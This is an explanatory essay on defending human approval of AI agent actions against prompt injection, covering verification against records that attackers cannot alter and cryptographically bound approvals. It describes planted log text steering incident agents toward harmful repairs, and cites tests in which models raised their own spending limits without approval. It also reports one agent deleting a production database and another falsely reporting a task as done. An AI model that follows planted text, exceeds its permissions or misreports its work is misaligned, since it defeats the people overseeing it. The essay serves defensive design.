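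Withholding the reasoning can also make honest mistakes harder to catch. If the incident agent has confused two services with similar names, its explanation might reveal the mix-up when the card does not. Whether to show the reasoning depends on what the agent has read. The reviewer could see it freely if the agent works only from internal documents that no outsider can edit, but not if it reads the logs of a public web server.

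### Decisions about the untrusted text itself

Sometimes the reviewer has to read what an outsider wrote. Suppose an employee reports a suspicious email and an agent proposes deleting every copy in the company. The reviewer cannot tell whether the email is phishing without looking at it. The agent's summary would be a poor substitute, because the email may contain text meant to change the agent's verdict. The screen should show the original as quoted text, with links and images disabled, alongside the delivery details that the company's mail server recorded separately.

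A complaint is harder to withhold. If a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund, the company may have no other evidence of the damage, though it knows the price, the delivery date and how many refunds the customer has already had. The reviewer needs the customer's account as well as these records, even though the customer may be lying. Customer-service staff faced this problem long before AI agents, and a company can limit its losses by capping the refund that one employee may approve.

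Text that is part of the action must also stay visible. If the agent proposes sending an email, the reviewer has to see the body, because that is what she is approving. Kodathala and colleagues' shortened card let more attacks through because it showed only a payee and an amount.

The remaining text, such as the claim about the supplier, serves only to argue for an action and is the best candidate for withholding.

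### Removing the text before the agent reads it

A company can also remove planted claims from what the agent reads, so that the agent doesn't repeat them. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested an attack on incident agents and then a defence of this kind in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (USENIX Security 2026). AIOps is the industry's name for using AI to run IT systems.

In the attack, an outsider with no special access leaves text in the telemetry that gives a plausible but false cause for a fault and recommends a harmful repair. The researchers tried this on three test applications with two agent designs, two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs, running each combination five times. The agents proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 runs. A self-checking agent with GPT-4.1, the newer model, still did so 82% of the time. Crude orders to ignore earlier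 instructions never worked, but the researchers tried them in only one setting.

The agents often added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the server software. Pasquini and colleagues expect these details to make the diagnosis more convincing to a human reviewer, but they did not test this on people. If they are right, the agent's narration could be more persuasive than anything the outsider could have written, because the outsider did not know these details.

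Of three detectors, two missed every planted-text attack and the third caught 15%. The researchers' own defence, AIOpsShield, removes all text that an outsider could have written, without judging whether it is malicious.

Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends a unique marker through the application's public inputs and looks for it in the telemetry. An outsider could put text wherever the marker appears. The system then builds a template for each kind of entry, recording which fields are untrusted. When the agent requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels such as "User#12". Identical contents always get the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused 20 errors, but not what that user typed.

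The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. When the researchers repeated their attacks with the defence in place, none succeeded. They also tested the agent on 12 faults, three times each, with no attack under way. It succeeded in 18 of the 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it.

The small loss is encouraging, but the agent failed five of the 12 tasks every time, with or without AIOpsShield, so those tasks could not have shown any loss. The faults, such as a wrongly configured port, also had nothing to do with what users type. If a customer's unusual surname were crashing a program, the agent would see only a label in place of the surname.

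The defence also depends on thorough preparation. It can miss an input that nobody tested or an entry with no regular structure. It does not cover other material the agent reads, such as tickets, and the researchers did not test it against attacks designed to get around it.

For the incident agent, this kind of cleaning would be better than hiding the claim later. The agent would receive a label in place of the outsider's text about a supplier and a ticket, so it could not repeat those details on the engineer's screen. AIOpsShield also leaves the raw telemetry unchanged, so the engineer could still look up the original entry.

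### The quarantined model

Some agents cannot do their work unless a model reads untrusted text. In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting the work of such agents between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's instructions, makes the plan and uses the tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes two ways to use the quarantined model's output. The system can restrict the output to values such as yes or no, a number or one of a few categories, or it can store the output in a variable that the privileged model cannot read. The privileged model can still pass the variable to a tool, and ordinary software fills in the contents when the tool runs.

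In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A quarantined model reads each file and outputs only whether it contains an invoice, so a malicious file cannot make the agent send other files. At worst, the file can be misclassified as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by writing a fake one.

The variable protects the privileged model, but not a person who later reads the contents. If the quarantined model drafts an email reply, planted text can alter the draft, and the system will send it without the privileged model seeing it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, includes a case in which the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply that the system then sends.

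Only the restricted values help much on an approval screen. In the firewall example, a quarantined model could read the log and fill in a short form giving the type of fault, the affected service and whether the text contains a claim that somebody approved a change. Trusted code would check that each answer was one of the permitted options before printing it on the card. The outsider might get the model to choose a wrong option, but could not add their own text to the card.

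### How much a restricted field can carry

A field with eight options can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, so an outsider can only choose among eight phrases that the company wrote. A free-text field of 200 characters, drawn from the 95 printable ASCII characters, can carry 200 × log₂ 95, or about 1,300 bits. Ordinary English uses only part of that capacity, but 200 characters are still enough for an outsider to name a supplier, cite a ticket and claim that the request is urgent.

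Capacity grows with the number of fields. Ten fields with eight options each can together carry 30 bits, or about a billion combinations, though all of them use only the company's own phrases. A designer should be more careful about letting the privileged model question the quarantined model without limit, because about 440 three-bit answers could in principle carry as much information as the 200 characters.

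Bits measure how much information an attacker can send, but even a very short message can do great harm. The reviewer's choice to approve or refuse is a single bit. An IPv4 address is only 32 bits, and in the firewall example it is the only thing the outsider has to get past the engineer.

Experiments also show that restriction helps but does not solve the problem. When Pandey and Bhujang planted text in logs, it distorted the model's output 26.6% of the time on average with no defence. The rate fell to 13.2% when they cleaned the log fields and to 11.8% when they restricted the output to fixed forms. When the model was asked to recommend a response, the planted text could make it answer that a confirmed attack required no action. A reviewer would find that answer easy to read and have no reason to doubt it.

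A single value can also hide the fact that a text has two parts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a furniture shop's chatbot whose filter gives one verdict on whether a question is about furniture, so a question that is only half about furniture may get through. Similarly, "connection failure" would correctly describe a log entry that records a real failure, but would leave out a claim planted in the same entry.

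An outsider can influence a value without the value showing it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives the example of a plan that sends the number 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers come from the trusted plan, so either could pass a check on where it came from, even though the outsider may have decided which one the system sent.

The company can reduce these risks through its choice of options. The options should describe the text, for example as "mentions an approval", and not state conclusions such as "approved" or "no action needed", which a reviewer could mistake for the result of a check. The list also needs a "cannot tell" option, so that the model does not have to guess.

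### Labelling text and showing it later

As a middle option, a company can show the reviewer untrusted text with a label of its origin, such as "web server log, text supplied by a visitor". Code has to attach the label when a tool returns its data, because an outsider can write a false label into the text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which a single planted line defeated a simple origin check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Matching each result to the tool call that produced it solved the problem.

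Summaries then have to keep the label. The same paper cites tests in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory software and model kept a claim but lost the limits on its source's authority. But if a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one untrusted log entry makes the whole summary untrusted, and a reviewer who sees "untrusted" on every item will soon ignore the word. Summarising trusted and untrusted material separately avoids this.

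The interface can also keep the text hidden until the reviewer opens it, as Kodathala and colleagues' card does with the agent's explanation. The researchers did not test how often people open the explanation, or whether the warning above it makes it less persuasive.

In a stricter design, the engineer gives a first answer before she sees any narration. She chooses "approve", "refuse" or "need more evidence", and can open the narration only after the system records her choice. Buçinca and colleagues tested the same idea with some success, but without an attacker, so the benefit for approvals is plausible but unproven.

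The reviewer's first answer, given before she sees the agent's explanation, is most useful when she later changes it. If the explanation leads her to refuse an action she had first approved, the usual result is a delay, although an attacker might occasionally want to block a genuine repair. If it leads her to approve an action she had first refused, her decision rests on text that an outsider may have influenced. The system could therefore accept a change to refusal but require evidence from another source before accepting a change to approval.

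This takes time, so a company would probably reserve it for actions as serious as a firewall change.

### Keeping full records

The company should still record any text it withholds from the reviewer. AWS recommends storing the whole file, including the agent's reasoning, before the system notifies the reviewer, and letting her open it on the page where she decides. If the agent reads untrusted text, this would put its reasoning one click from the approve button, so the company could prevent her from opening the file until she has given her first answer.

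*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends keeping the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. The audit log it describes is out of the agent's reach, and each entry includes a hash (a short code calculated from the data) of the previous entry, so that later tampering is detectable. The company should also save the exact screen the reviewer saw. Otherwise, an investigator who reads the full text may assume that the reviewer had read it too. Investigators will also encounter the planted text, but they can read the original slowly, suspecting that something went wrong.

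### The firewall screen, item by item

The engineer's screen could combine these methods as follows:

| Item | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The address and the proposed change | Keep | This is what she is approving |
| The effect on traffic, and the note that this is the first request for the address | Keep | Trusted code produces both without using the log text |
| The monitoring alert | Keep, with its origin | It shows that connections really are failing, though an outsider may have caused the failures |
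| The type of fault and the affected service | Restrict to fixed lists | She needs to know what the agent is trying to repair, but not in an outsider's words |
| Ticket number 4411 | Restrict to digits, marked "from visitor's text, not checked" | It tells her where to look and is no evidence of approval |
| The claim that a supplier owns the address | Withhold, and show "Owner: not confirmed" | An outsider's word cannot establish ownership |
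| The agent's explanation | Withhold until she has given a first answer | It repeats the outsider's claims as if they were the agent's findings |
| The original log entry | Quote on request, with its origin | A failed web request that mentions a supplier and a ticket may look suspicious |
| The comment that the agent attached to the change | Remove the field from the firewall tool | The comment is part of the change, so hiding it would make the card inaccurate |
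| The other log entries and the agent's full reasoning | Withhold and store | She has no time to read them during an outage, but investigators may need them |

The screen shows "Owner: not confirmed" because the reviewer might take a blank space to mean that ownership does not matter. Showing the ticket number is a compromise. If it were hidden, she could not be swayed by it, but she would also lose her quickest way to find and read the ticket. It would be safer for trusted code to look up the ticket first and show her what it found.

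This screen gives the engineer much less reason to believe in the supplier, but she still does not know who owns the address. "Need more evidence" is probably the right answer, and she is more likely to choose it if she can find that evidence in seconds.

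## Checking the facts in sources the agent cannot alter

The on-call engineer needs independent verification of who owns the address, which means checking a source that neither the agent nor the suspected attacker can alter.

### Who can write to the source and who chooses the route

Whether a source is independent depends first on who can edit it. If only two people in the purchasing department can edit the supplier register, neither the outsider nor the incident agent can change it. A shared page of supplier addresses is much weaker evidence if the agent can edit it, because planted text could lead the agent to change it.

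An agent's write access is easy to underestimate. Jarmak warns that an agent may be able to reach more than its list of tools shows, by taking on another role, finding a stored password or asking a less restricted service to act for it. In one self-reported incident that Jarmak describes, an agent deleted a company's production database in nine seconds, and the company could not recover its backups because the same credentials gave access to both. Similarly, two records of a supplier's address are not independent sources if a single stolen password can change both.

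The reviewer also has to reach the source by a route the attacker did not choose, such as a phone number she looked up herself. Someone who calls the number in a fraudulent letter will not reach the bank, however good the bank's records are.

A reliable source may not establish the fact being checked. The firewall's records might confirm that it blocked traffic from 203.0.113.24 tonight. Nobody outside the company can edit those records, but the outsider could have created the entry by trying to connect. The entry would show that somebody used the address, but not who owns it.

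### Checks that repeat the exposure

Opening the log entry that the agent cited would only show the engineer that the agent had quoted it correctly.

A second model that reads the same log may notice a mistake in the first model's reasoning, but it also reads the same planted text. Jarmak recommends a separate reviewer that starts from the evidence and tries to disprove each claim, but notes that this reviewer may share the first model's training biases or receive the same misleading documents. A reviewer that has only the log cannot establish who owns a network address.

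Jarmak gives an example that involves no attacker. A coding agent resumed a task that an earlier attempt had left unfinished. The task list was almost complete and the folder contained no half-finished edits, so the agent ticked off the remaining steps and reported success, but the earlier attempt had changed nothing. The list, the tidy folder and the agent's notes all supported the same conclusion because they came from the failed attempt. Comparing the files with their original versions would have exposed the error.

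### Asking the account under suspicion

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI agents that used email and the chat service Discord. One researcher emailed two of the agents from his own address. He claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts.

Both agents correctly rejected the story, which the researcher had made up. But they then confirmed their owner's identity by messaging his Discord account and receiving the reply "I am still me, your creator". An impostor in control of the account would have sent much the same reply.

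Bayes' rule shows why the reply was worthless. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio:

P(this answer if the claim is true) ÷ P(this answer if the claim is false)

If an attacker can produce the reassuring answer at will, the reviewer is about as likely to see it when the claim is false as when it is true, so it barely changes the odds that the claim is true. A good check would probably come out differently if the claim were false.

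The agents also compared their conclusions, and one praised their agreement as "good redundancy". But both relied on the same Discord account, so a real impostor would have fooled them both.

The researcher then offered other proof, such as photographs. One agent refused it because accepting it would let him "define what counts as proof". Shapira and colleagues consider this reasoning sound, but note that an owner who had really lost his accounts could not have regained the agents' trust, because they had no trusted third party to ask. An owner can arrange one beforehand, for example by naming a colleague the agents may contact outside Discord.

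This was one exchange in an exploratory study, so it does not show how often agents make the mistake. People make the same mistake when they reply to a suspicious email to ask whether it is genuine.

### Call-backs in payment fraud

Accounts departments have faced this problem for years in business email compromise, where a fraudster poses as a supplier or an executive, often from a genuine email account he has broken into, and asks for a payment or a change of bank details. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints about it in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion.

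A correct email address is poor evidence of who sent a message when a fraudster may control the account. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) therefore advises companies to confirm changes to account information through a second channel, such as a phone call. An older advice page, also called *Business Email Compromise*, tells readers to look up the company's number themselves. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* warns against using any phone number or email address in the message.

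The phone number on file also needs protection, because a fraudster could change it first and then answer the call-back himself. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* recommends verifying changes to contact information as well as to bank details.

CBS News' *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general finds* reports that in December 2024 a fraudster posing as someone at a supplier submitted a false supplier contact form to the city of Baltimore. City employees later approved a change to the supplier's bank details, and the city sent the fraudster $1.52 million, of which it recovered $721,236. SC Media's *Baltimore loses over $1.5M from cyber fraud* reports that the accounts department had failed to adopt safeguards after similar scams in 2019 and 2022. The department agreed that weak verification had made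 the theft possible.

Criminals have also begun to clone voices for this kind of fraud, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*, so a familiar voice on an incoming call is weak evidence. The protection comes from an employee dialing a number the company already had.

The main argument for call-backs is that a fraudster who controls an email account usually does not control the supplier's telephone as well. The FBI's notices don't include a figure for how much fraud call-backs prevent, and the loss totals can't be used to work one out because they don't separate companies that made the call from those that did not. Baltimore is an example of what can happen when verification is weak, but one case can't show how often a call would have helped.

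### From claims to results

A company can build the same kind of check into an approval request in four steps:

1. List the claims on which the decision depends, meaning those that would change the answer if they were false.
2. Name the system of record for each claim, the system that the company treats as authoritative for that fact.
3. Fetch the values with code that the agent does not control, using search terms from the proposed action.
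4. Show the reviewer whether each source agrees with the claim, conflicts with it or leaves it "not verifiable".

The company should complete the first two steps in advance for each type of action. If the agent chose the sources during an outage, planted text could influence its choice.

Jarmak's rule for the third step is to take the observation from the system that owns the state being checked. To check a cloud setting, for example, the code should read it back from the cloud provider. The result should go straight to the approval screen, because Choi and colleagues showed that an agent that has read planted text may repeat false metadata as if a tool had returned it. The code also needs its own read-only credentials, so that a fault in it cannot change the records.

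A "not verifiable" result should come with a reason, such as the source being offline or having no record of the address. A missing entry is strong evidence against a claim if the register is supposed to be complete, but weak evidence if staff update it only once a month. Jarmak distinguishes a check that failed to run from a subject that failed the check, so a lookup that times out counts neither for nor against the claim. The code must never treat a timeout as agreement, since an attacker might be able to cause one by overloading the source.

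Sources can also contradict each other. Jarmak recommends deciding in advance which record takes precedence, and marking a state as unknown when the records do not establish it. Otherwise a tired engineer has to guess whether a new ticket overrides an old register entry.

The best experimental support is still Shayoni and colleagues' test of a program that compared changes with approval records. Jarmak's evidence on containment is weaker because it consists of incident reports and accounts from single organisations, with no controlled comparison.

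### Checking the firewall request

Suppose the connection records show which supplier's traffic stopped tonight. The engineer's screen could then present these checks:

| Claim | Source and search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague with the right authority approved this address | Change system, searched for approvals of 203.0.113.24 | Conflict: no approval found; ticket 4411 approves 198.51.100.7 |
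| The address belongs to the supplier | Supplier register, searched for 203.0.113.24 | Not verifiable: no entry, and the register may be out of date |
| The supplier has moved its systems | The supplier, through the phone number in the register | Awaiting the engineer's call |

The company records approved changes to its network in the change system. The code searches this system by address because the outsider chose the ticket number. Ticket 4411 is a real approval for a real supplier, and an engineer who opened it in a hurry might see the word "approved" and stop checking. Searching by address finds every approval that could justify this change, whichever ticket the outsider cites.

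The conflict is a good reason to refuse, but the supplier may have moved without telling anyone, so she calls the number on file. She should ask which address the supplier now uses, without reading out the one on her screen. A half-asleep contact may agree to an address he hears, but he is unlikely to volunteer the outsider's address. If he says the supplier has not moved, she refuses the change and looks for another cause of the outage.

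If he gives 203.0.113.24, she has good evidence that the address is genuine. She may still need a colleague with authority over supplier access to approve the access, because the supplier can't confirm that the company permits it.

### When an outsider can write to the ticket system

Suppose the change system shares a database with customer support, and anyone can open a ticket by email. An outsider could create a ticket claiming that the network team had approved the address. If the code only searched the text of tickets, it would report agreement. This would be worse than no check, because the screen would now show the outsider's claim as a verified fact.

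The code should instead read fields that an outsider cannot set, such as the approval status and the approver's name, which the software records only after a colleague has logged in. The outsider's ticket would then appear as an unapproved request.

Even a genuine approval can mislead if someone can edit the ticket afterwards. A colleague might approve one address, and someone might later replace it with another while the status stays "approved". Jarmak treats a verification result as valid only for the version examined. By the same rule, the code has to compare the proposed address with the version of the ticket that the colleague approved.

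The incident agent may have permission to update tickets so that it can keep colleagues informed. An outsider who influences the agent could then write to the ticket system through it. The company can withdraw the permission, or have the code ignore anything the agent's account wrote.

If an attacker has taken over the account of a colleague who can approve changes, the engineer can no longer rely on the ticket system. The supplier register could still help, but only if other people maintain it through other accounts. If a company automatically copies approved tickets into the register, one false ticket would put the same false information in both places. The engineer would then have to rely on the phone call, which is only safe if the attacker could not change the number on file.

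### What the checks cost

If a person must recheck everything an agent reports, the agent saves little work. This objection is correct for some tasks. For example, if a reviewer can judge an agent's summary of a long complaint only by reading the complaint, the summary saves her no time.

The firewall request is different because most of the agent's work doesn't need rechecking. The agent may have read thousands of log lines before making its proposal, but the decision depends on three claims, and code can look up two of them before the engineer opens the request. She makes a phone call only if the lookups don't settle the matter. Someone has to build and maintain the lookups, and keep the register up to date, for as long as the company uses them. A neglected register would produce so many false conflicts that engineers would learn to ignore all conflicts.

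Checks that take a person's time can depend on the possible harm. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the request is fraudulent, d is the probability that the check would reveal this, L is the loss it would prevent and c is the cost of the check. Baltimore's unrecovered loss was $803,384. If a phone call costs $50 in staff time and reveals nine frauds in ten, both of which are assumptions, calling pays for itself as long as more than about one change request in 14,500 is a fraud of that size. The same call would make no sense for a $20 refund.

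Payment practice already works roughly like this. Companies verify a change of bank details more carefully than a routine invoice. Kodathala and colleagues note that step-up authentication requires an extra factor only for risky transactions.

Some evidence suggests that most agent errors need only light checks. Jarmak cites a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions. In 90.5% of the episodes where an agent departed from what the developer wanted, the result was wasted effort and reduced trust but no irreversible harm. The study covered ordinary use and could not count errors that nobody noticed, so it is weak evidence about attacks.

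The formula also treats p as fixed, but an attacker will look for requests that the company doesn't check. One of the attacks Kodathala and colleagues list is splitting an action into pieces that each fall below a threshold. The company should therefore add up related requests before deciding whether to check them, and check a few of the small ones at random.

### Claims with no independent source

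Some claims have no independent source. A customer may be the only person who knows whether a lamp arrived broken, and any photograph would come from the same person. A company that has never dealt with a supplier has no contact details on file, so it must start with an outside source, such as an official business register or a customer it already trusts. Sometimes a source exists but can't be reached in time, for example because the supplier's office is closed until morning.

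When a fact cannot be checked, the screen should show "not verifiable" and the company's rule for such cases. Without a rule, the reviewer will probably rely on the agent's explanation, since it is the only account she has. Refusing every such request would shut out honest customers and new suppliers.

When nobody can check the claim, the company can still limit the harm if it is false. A cap on refunds does this well. Opening the firewall for only an hour would help much less, because an outsider may need only a few minutes inside the network. The engineer should therefore leave the address blocked until someone can confirm the claim.

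## Tying the approval to one person and one action

Suppose the supplier's contact gives 203.0.113.24 as the new address, a colleague with the right authority agrees, and the on-call engineer approves the change. Her decision protects the company only if the approval came from her and covers only the address she saw. Even if the screen is accurate, the agent might be able to give the approval in her place, or change the address after she has approved it.

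Binding makes an approval valid only for the exact action shown, which prevents the second problem. Preventing the first depends on where the approval is produced and whether the agent can reach it.

### Dynamic linking in payments

Banks faced the second problem when customers began to confirm online payments with one-time codes. An ordinary code shows that somebody has the customer's phone, but not which payment the customer meant to make, so a fraudster who obtains the code can use it for a different payment.

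Kodathala and colleagues drew on the European payment rules of 2018 for their criterion. Those rules require dynamic linking, which makes a code valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw. If a customer confirms a €50 payment to a plumber and a fraudster changes the amount to €5,000, the bank must reject the code.

An amount and a payee describe most of what matters about a payment. An agent's action can have many more details, such as a hidden recipient or the text of a command, so the approval has to be linked to all of them.

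### How a bound approval works

The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built handles an approval in six steps:

1. It rewrites the agent's tool call in a standard form that records the tool, every argument and its type, the person, the session and an expiry time. *Faramesh* (2026), another design for controlling agents, includes a similar step.
2. It computes a digest of this record, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the record changes.
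3. It sends the approval card to the engineer's phone. If she approves, she unlocks a passkey on the phone, which signs a number computed from the digest.
4. It checks the signature against the key it has on file for her.
5. When the agent asks to go ahead, the gateway marks the approval as used, so that nobody can use it again.
6. It carries out the action it stored in the first step. If the agent has sent a changed version with the approval number, the gateway refuses the request and nothing runs.

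A passkey is a pair of keys. The private key stays on the phone and makes signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them. At an ordinary login, a website sends a random number and the phone signs it to prove that the right device is present. The gateway replaces that number with one that depends on the action. Leaving out a fixed label, the calculation is:

h = H(action in standard form)

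c = H(h, approval number, random value, digest of any wider permission)

H is SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 bits. The phone's signature covers c. The gateway writes the items in the second line as labelled fields because, if it just joined them, approval 12 with random value 34 would look the same as approval 123 with random value 4.

The agent receives only the approval number. It never sees the card or the number to be signed, and there is no code for it to intercept. The calculations take a few milliseconds, so the main demands are the engineer's time and the work of building the gateway.

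### Changing one digit of the address

The engineer has approved 203.0.113.24. The table shows what the agent could try next.

| What the agent does | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| Sends only the approval number | Adds 203.0.113.24, the address it stored |
| Sends 203.0.113.25 with the same approval number | Finds that the digests differ and changes nothing |
| Uses the approval again after the company has removed the address | Refuses, because the approval has been used |
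| Waits until the approval has expired | Refuses, and the agent must ask again |

Changing one digit of the address changes about half of the digest's 256 bits. Any difference in the digest voids the approval, so the gateway does not have to check whether the new address looks suspicious.

Binding fixes only what the record contains. If the firewall tool accepted the name of a group, such as "suppliers", the approval would fix the name, but somebody could still change the group's members. The standard form should therefore replace names with the values they stand for.

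To stop the agent from bypassing the gateway, the firewall can accept changes only from the gateway. Alternatively, the gateway can issue a short-lived signed token containing the digest for the firewall to check. If several gateways can carry out the same action, they need a shared list of used approvals. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) states that a receipt checked offline cannot prove that no other system has used the same approval. It is an individual proposal submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, and is not a standard.

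Kodathala and colleagues simulated four kinds of attack that begin after the person has given approval. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session, and never succeeded against the full gateway. The researchers expected this because the gateway executes only the stored action, so an attacker cannot substitute another, and the result confirms that the software worked as designed.

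### Approving similar actions in advance

Approving every action separately is tiresome, so the gateway lets the reviewer tick "allow similar". The gateway writes this wider permission itself and includes its digest in what the phone signs. The permission can leave open an amount, up to a cap, and some free text of limited length, but never a recipient, account, file path or web address. It covers one tool in one session, has a maximum number of uses and expires.

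A wider permission can help or harm, depending on the kind of mistake the approver makes. In simulated attempts to redirect an action to a new recipient, offering the permission cut the attempts' success rate from 20% to 0% when the approver sometimes overlooked changed details. It raised the rate from 30% to 70% when the approver sometimes approved without reading, because one careless approval also covered later uses. The researchers chose the approvers' error rates, so the figures show the direction of each effect but do not predict its size. The permission would not suit the firewall, where each new address is a separate decision.

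### Ten runtimes, eight measurements

Most developers use the approval feature of a runtime, the software that runs an agent's loop, rather than build a gateway. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, running tests on nine and reading the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. Two of the runtimes each offer two ways to ask a person, so the results have twelve rows. The researchers could measure binding in eight of them.

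| Binding | Approval feature | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Passed (3) | OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's code approval, the Model Context Protocol's Python library | The approved action is the one that runs |
| Partial (1) | Google ADK | Binding holds unless somebody can write to the stored session |
| Failed (4) | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI's approval hook | The action can change between approval and execution |

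The researchers rated the CrewAI gap low severity. Single use was also unreliable. In five rows, an approval worked only once during a normal run but worked again if somebody restored an earlier saved state. One of the five was the OpenAI Agents SDK, which had passed on binding. AutoGen's code approval and CrewAI's hook passed on single use because they require a new approval for every call.

None of the ten runtimes produces a signed approval record that a third party could verify. This finding comes from reading the programming interfaces, which is a reasonable way to establish that a feature is missing. The runtimes store an approval as an ordinary value in the agent's saved state, so anyone who can edit that state could presumably forge one.

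The audit covers each runtime's documented feature, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps. It leaves out Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, which are proprietary. Its results could soon be out of date, although the problem in Agno was present in all three releases tested, including the latest.

In most of these runtimes, the approval code runs inside the agent's own process, so an attacker who controls that process also controls the approval. The researchers treated this as a failure by definition and left it out of their counts. They did not measure who could produce an approval.

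### Microsoft's design and the Agent Payments Protocol

Two designs from large companies already bind approvals. Microsoft's is part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, which enforces policy on agents as they run, according to Siddique (2026), a member of the team behind the toolkit. Kodathala and colleagues called Microsoft's design the strongest outside design they tested. Its digest covers the whole action, each approval works once, and a language model's opinion cannot count as a person's approval.

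Microsoft's toolkit writes some decimal numbers in a non-standard way, so a checker written in another programming language could reject a valid approval. This is inconvenient, but it does not let an unapproved action through. The larger gap is that the approver does not sign the action, and the design relies on the surrounding application to prevent the agent from accessing the approval.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed for purchases by agents, uses signatures. Under the current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant signs a description of the purchase. The user then signs two mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment, and both contain a digest of the merchant's description. If the agent changes the basket, the digests no longer match. The user gives consent on a "trusted surface", which must run predictable code without a language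 model.

AP2 also has an autonomous mode for when the user is away. The user signs limits in advance, such as a budget, and the agent signs the final purchase with its own key. The other parties check the purchase against the limits. Like "allow similar", this is a wider permission, with the weakness that nobody sees the final purchase before it goes through. Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2's signed limits held in their tests, but that a total budget holds only if the company using the protocol tracks earlier spending.

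AP2 is still being standardised. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passkeys, reports that Google has contributed AP2 to the alliance. Mastercard contributed a companion system for proving what a user authorised.

### When the agent controls the computer

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) examines who can produce an approval. Its title stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", meaning human approval that an agent cannot take over. In the paper's model, a person uses a computer that the agent fully controls, including its screen and keyboard. A separate service, such as the firewall gateway, must decide whether the person approved an action.

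They require any approval method to ensure that the service accepts an approval when the person really approves the action, and never accepts one for an action that the person did not see and approve.

Their first theorem is that no method can meet both requirements if the person can reach the service only through that computer. The agent can run a copy of the person's side of the exchange and have the copy answer yes. The service receives the same messages a genuine approval would produce, so it must accept them. A password does not help, because the person has to type it into the same computer, where the agent can read it and attach it to another action.

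In tests on a commercial cryptocurrency wallet, nine of ten models raised their own spending limit at least once without the required approval.

An approval method therefore needs a trusted entity outside the agent's control. This could be a phone, a secure chip inside the same computer or even a bank branch. A second theorem proves that having one is not enough, and gives the exact conditions under which a secure method exists:

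- The person can send the trusted entity something the agent cannot forge, or the entity can show the person something the agent cannot read.
- The trusted entity can send the service something the agent cannot forge, or the service can send the entity something the agent cannot read.

Showing an engineer a one-time code in private can work as well as protecting her reply. Suppose a trusted device privately shows her the proposed change with a fresh code that is valid only for that change. She can safely type the code into a compromised computer, because the agent cannot use it for anything else. The service must also know which key belongs to the device. Otherwise, the agent can pose as the device and give the service its own key.

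### Attested keys

The service needs to distinguish a real device's key from one the agent made up. Breckenridge and colleagues require attestation, a statement certifying that a genuine device generated the key. The service can trace this statement back to the device's manufacturer or, for a phone, to Google or Apple.

Attestation is enough if the person is honest. But a person might copy the key and give it to the agent, either because they are tired of approving requests or because they want to blame the agent later. To rule this out, the attestation must also show that nobody can extract the key from the device. Breckenridge and colleagues call a method strong if it is secure even against such a person, and weak if it is secure only when the person is honest.

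Many familiar devices are neither:

| Device | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Codes by text message or email | Neither | The agent may be able to read or imitate the message |
| Security key without a screen | Neither | The person cannot see what the key signs |
| Typical phone app with an "approve" button | Neither | The service gets no attestation of the key |
| Ledger hardware wallet, using a key derived from the recovery phrase | Weak | The owner can copy the key |
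| Ledger wallet with a purpose-built app, or Wultra's Talisman token | Strong | The device shows the action, and the key cannot leave it |

A trusted device is not sufficient. A security key, for example, holds an attested private key that cannot be extracted, but the person has to rely on the agent's computer to describe the action.

Kodathala and colleagues' proofs similarly assume that only the holder of the device can register a person's first passkey. Using proof software, they found that without this assumption the agent could register its own passkey. Their gateway therefore requires a one-time registration link, delivered by another route. A company that registers its engineers' phones in person could probably get the same assurance for honest staff, although Breckenridge and colleagues left in-person methods out of their classification of devices.

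### The Countersign prototype

Countersign, Breckenridge and colleagues' prototype, uses an ordinary Android phone or iPhone as the trusted entity. When a person enrols, the phone creates a key pair in its secure hardware and sends the public key to the service, with evidence from Google's or Apple's systems that the app is genuine. For each request, the app displays the action and asks for a fingerprint or face scan before the phone signs. The sensor sends its reading straight to the secure hardware, so software cannot fake a scan the way it could fake a tap on the screen.

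Countersign's core is small, with about 800 lines of code for the service and 150 for each phone app. The researchers urge makers of existing approval apps to offer a similar mode, since they already have most of the mechanisms it needs. But these apps often let users fall back on text messages or restore their keys from a backup. These options help people who lose a phone, but they also undo the guarantee. Countersign has no recovery process yet.

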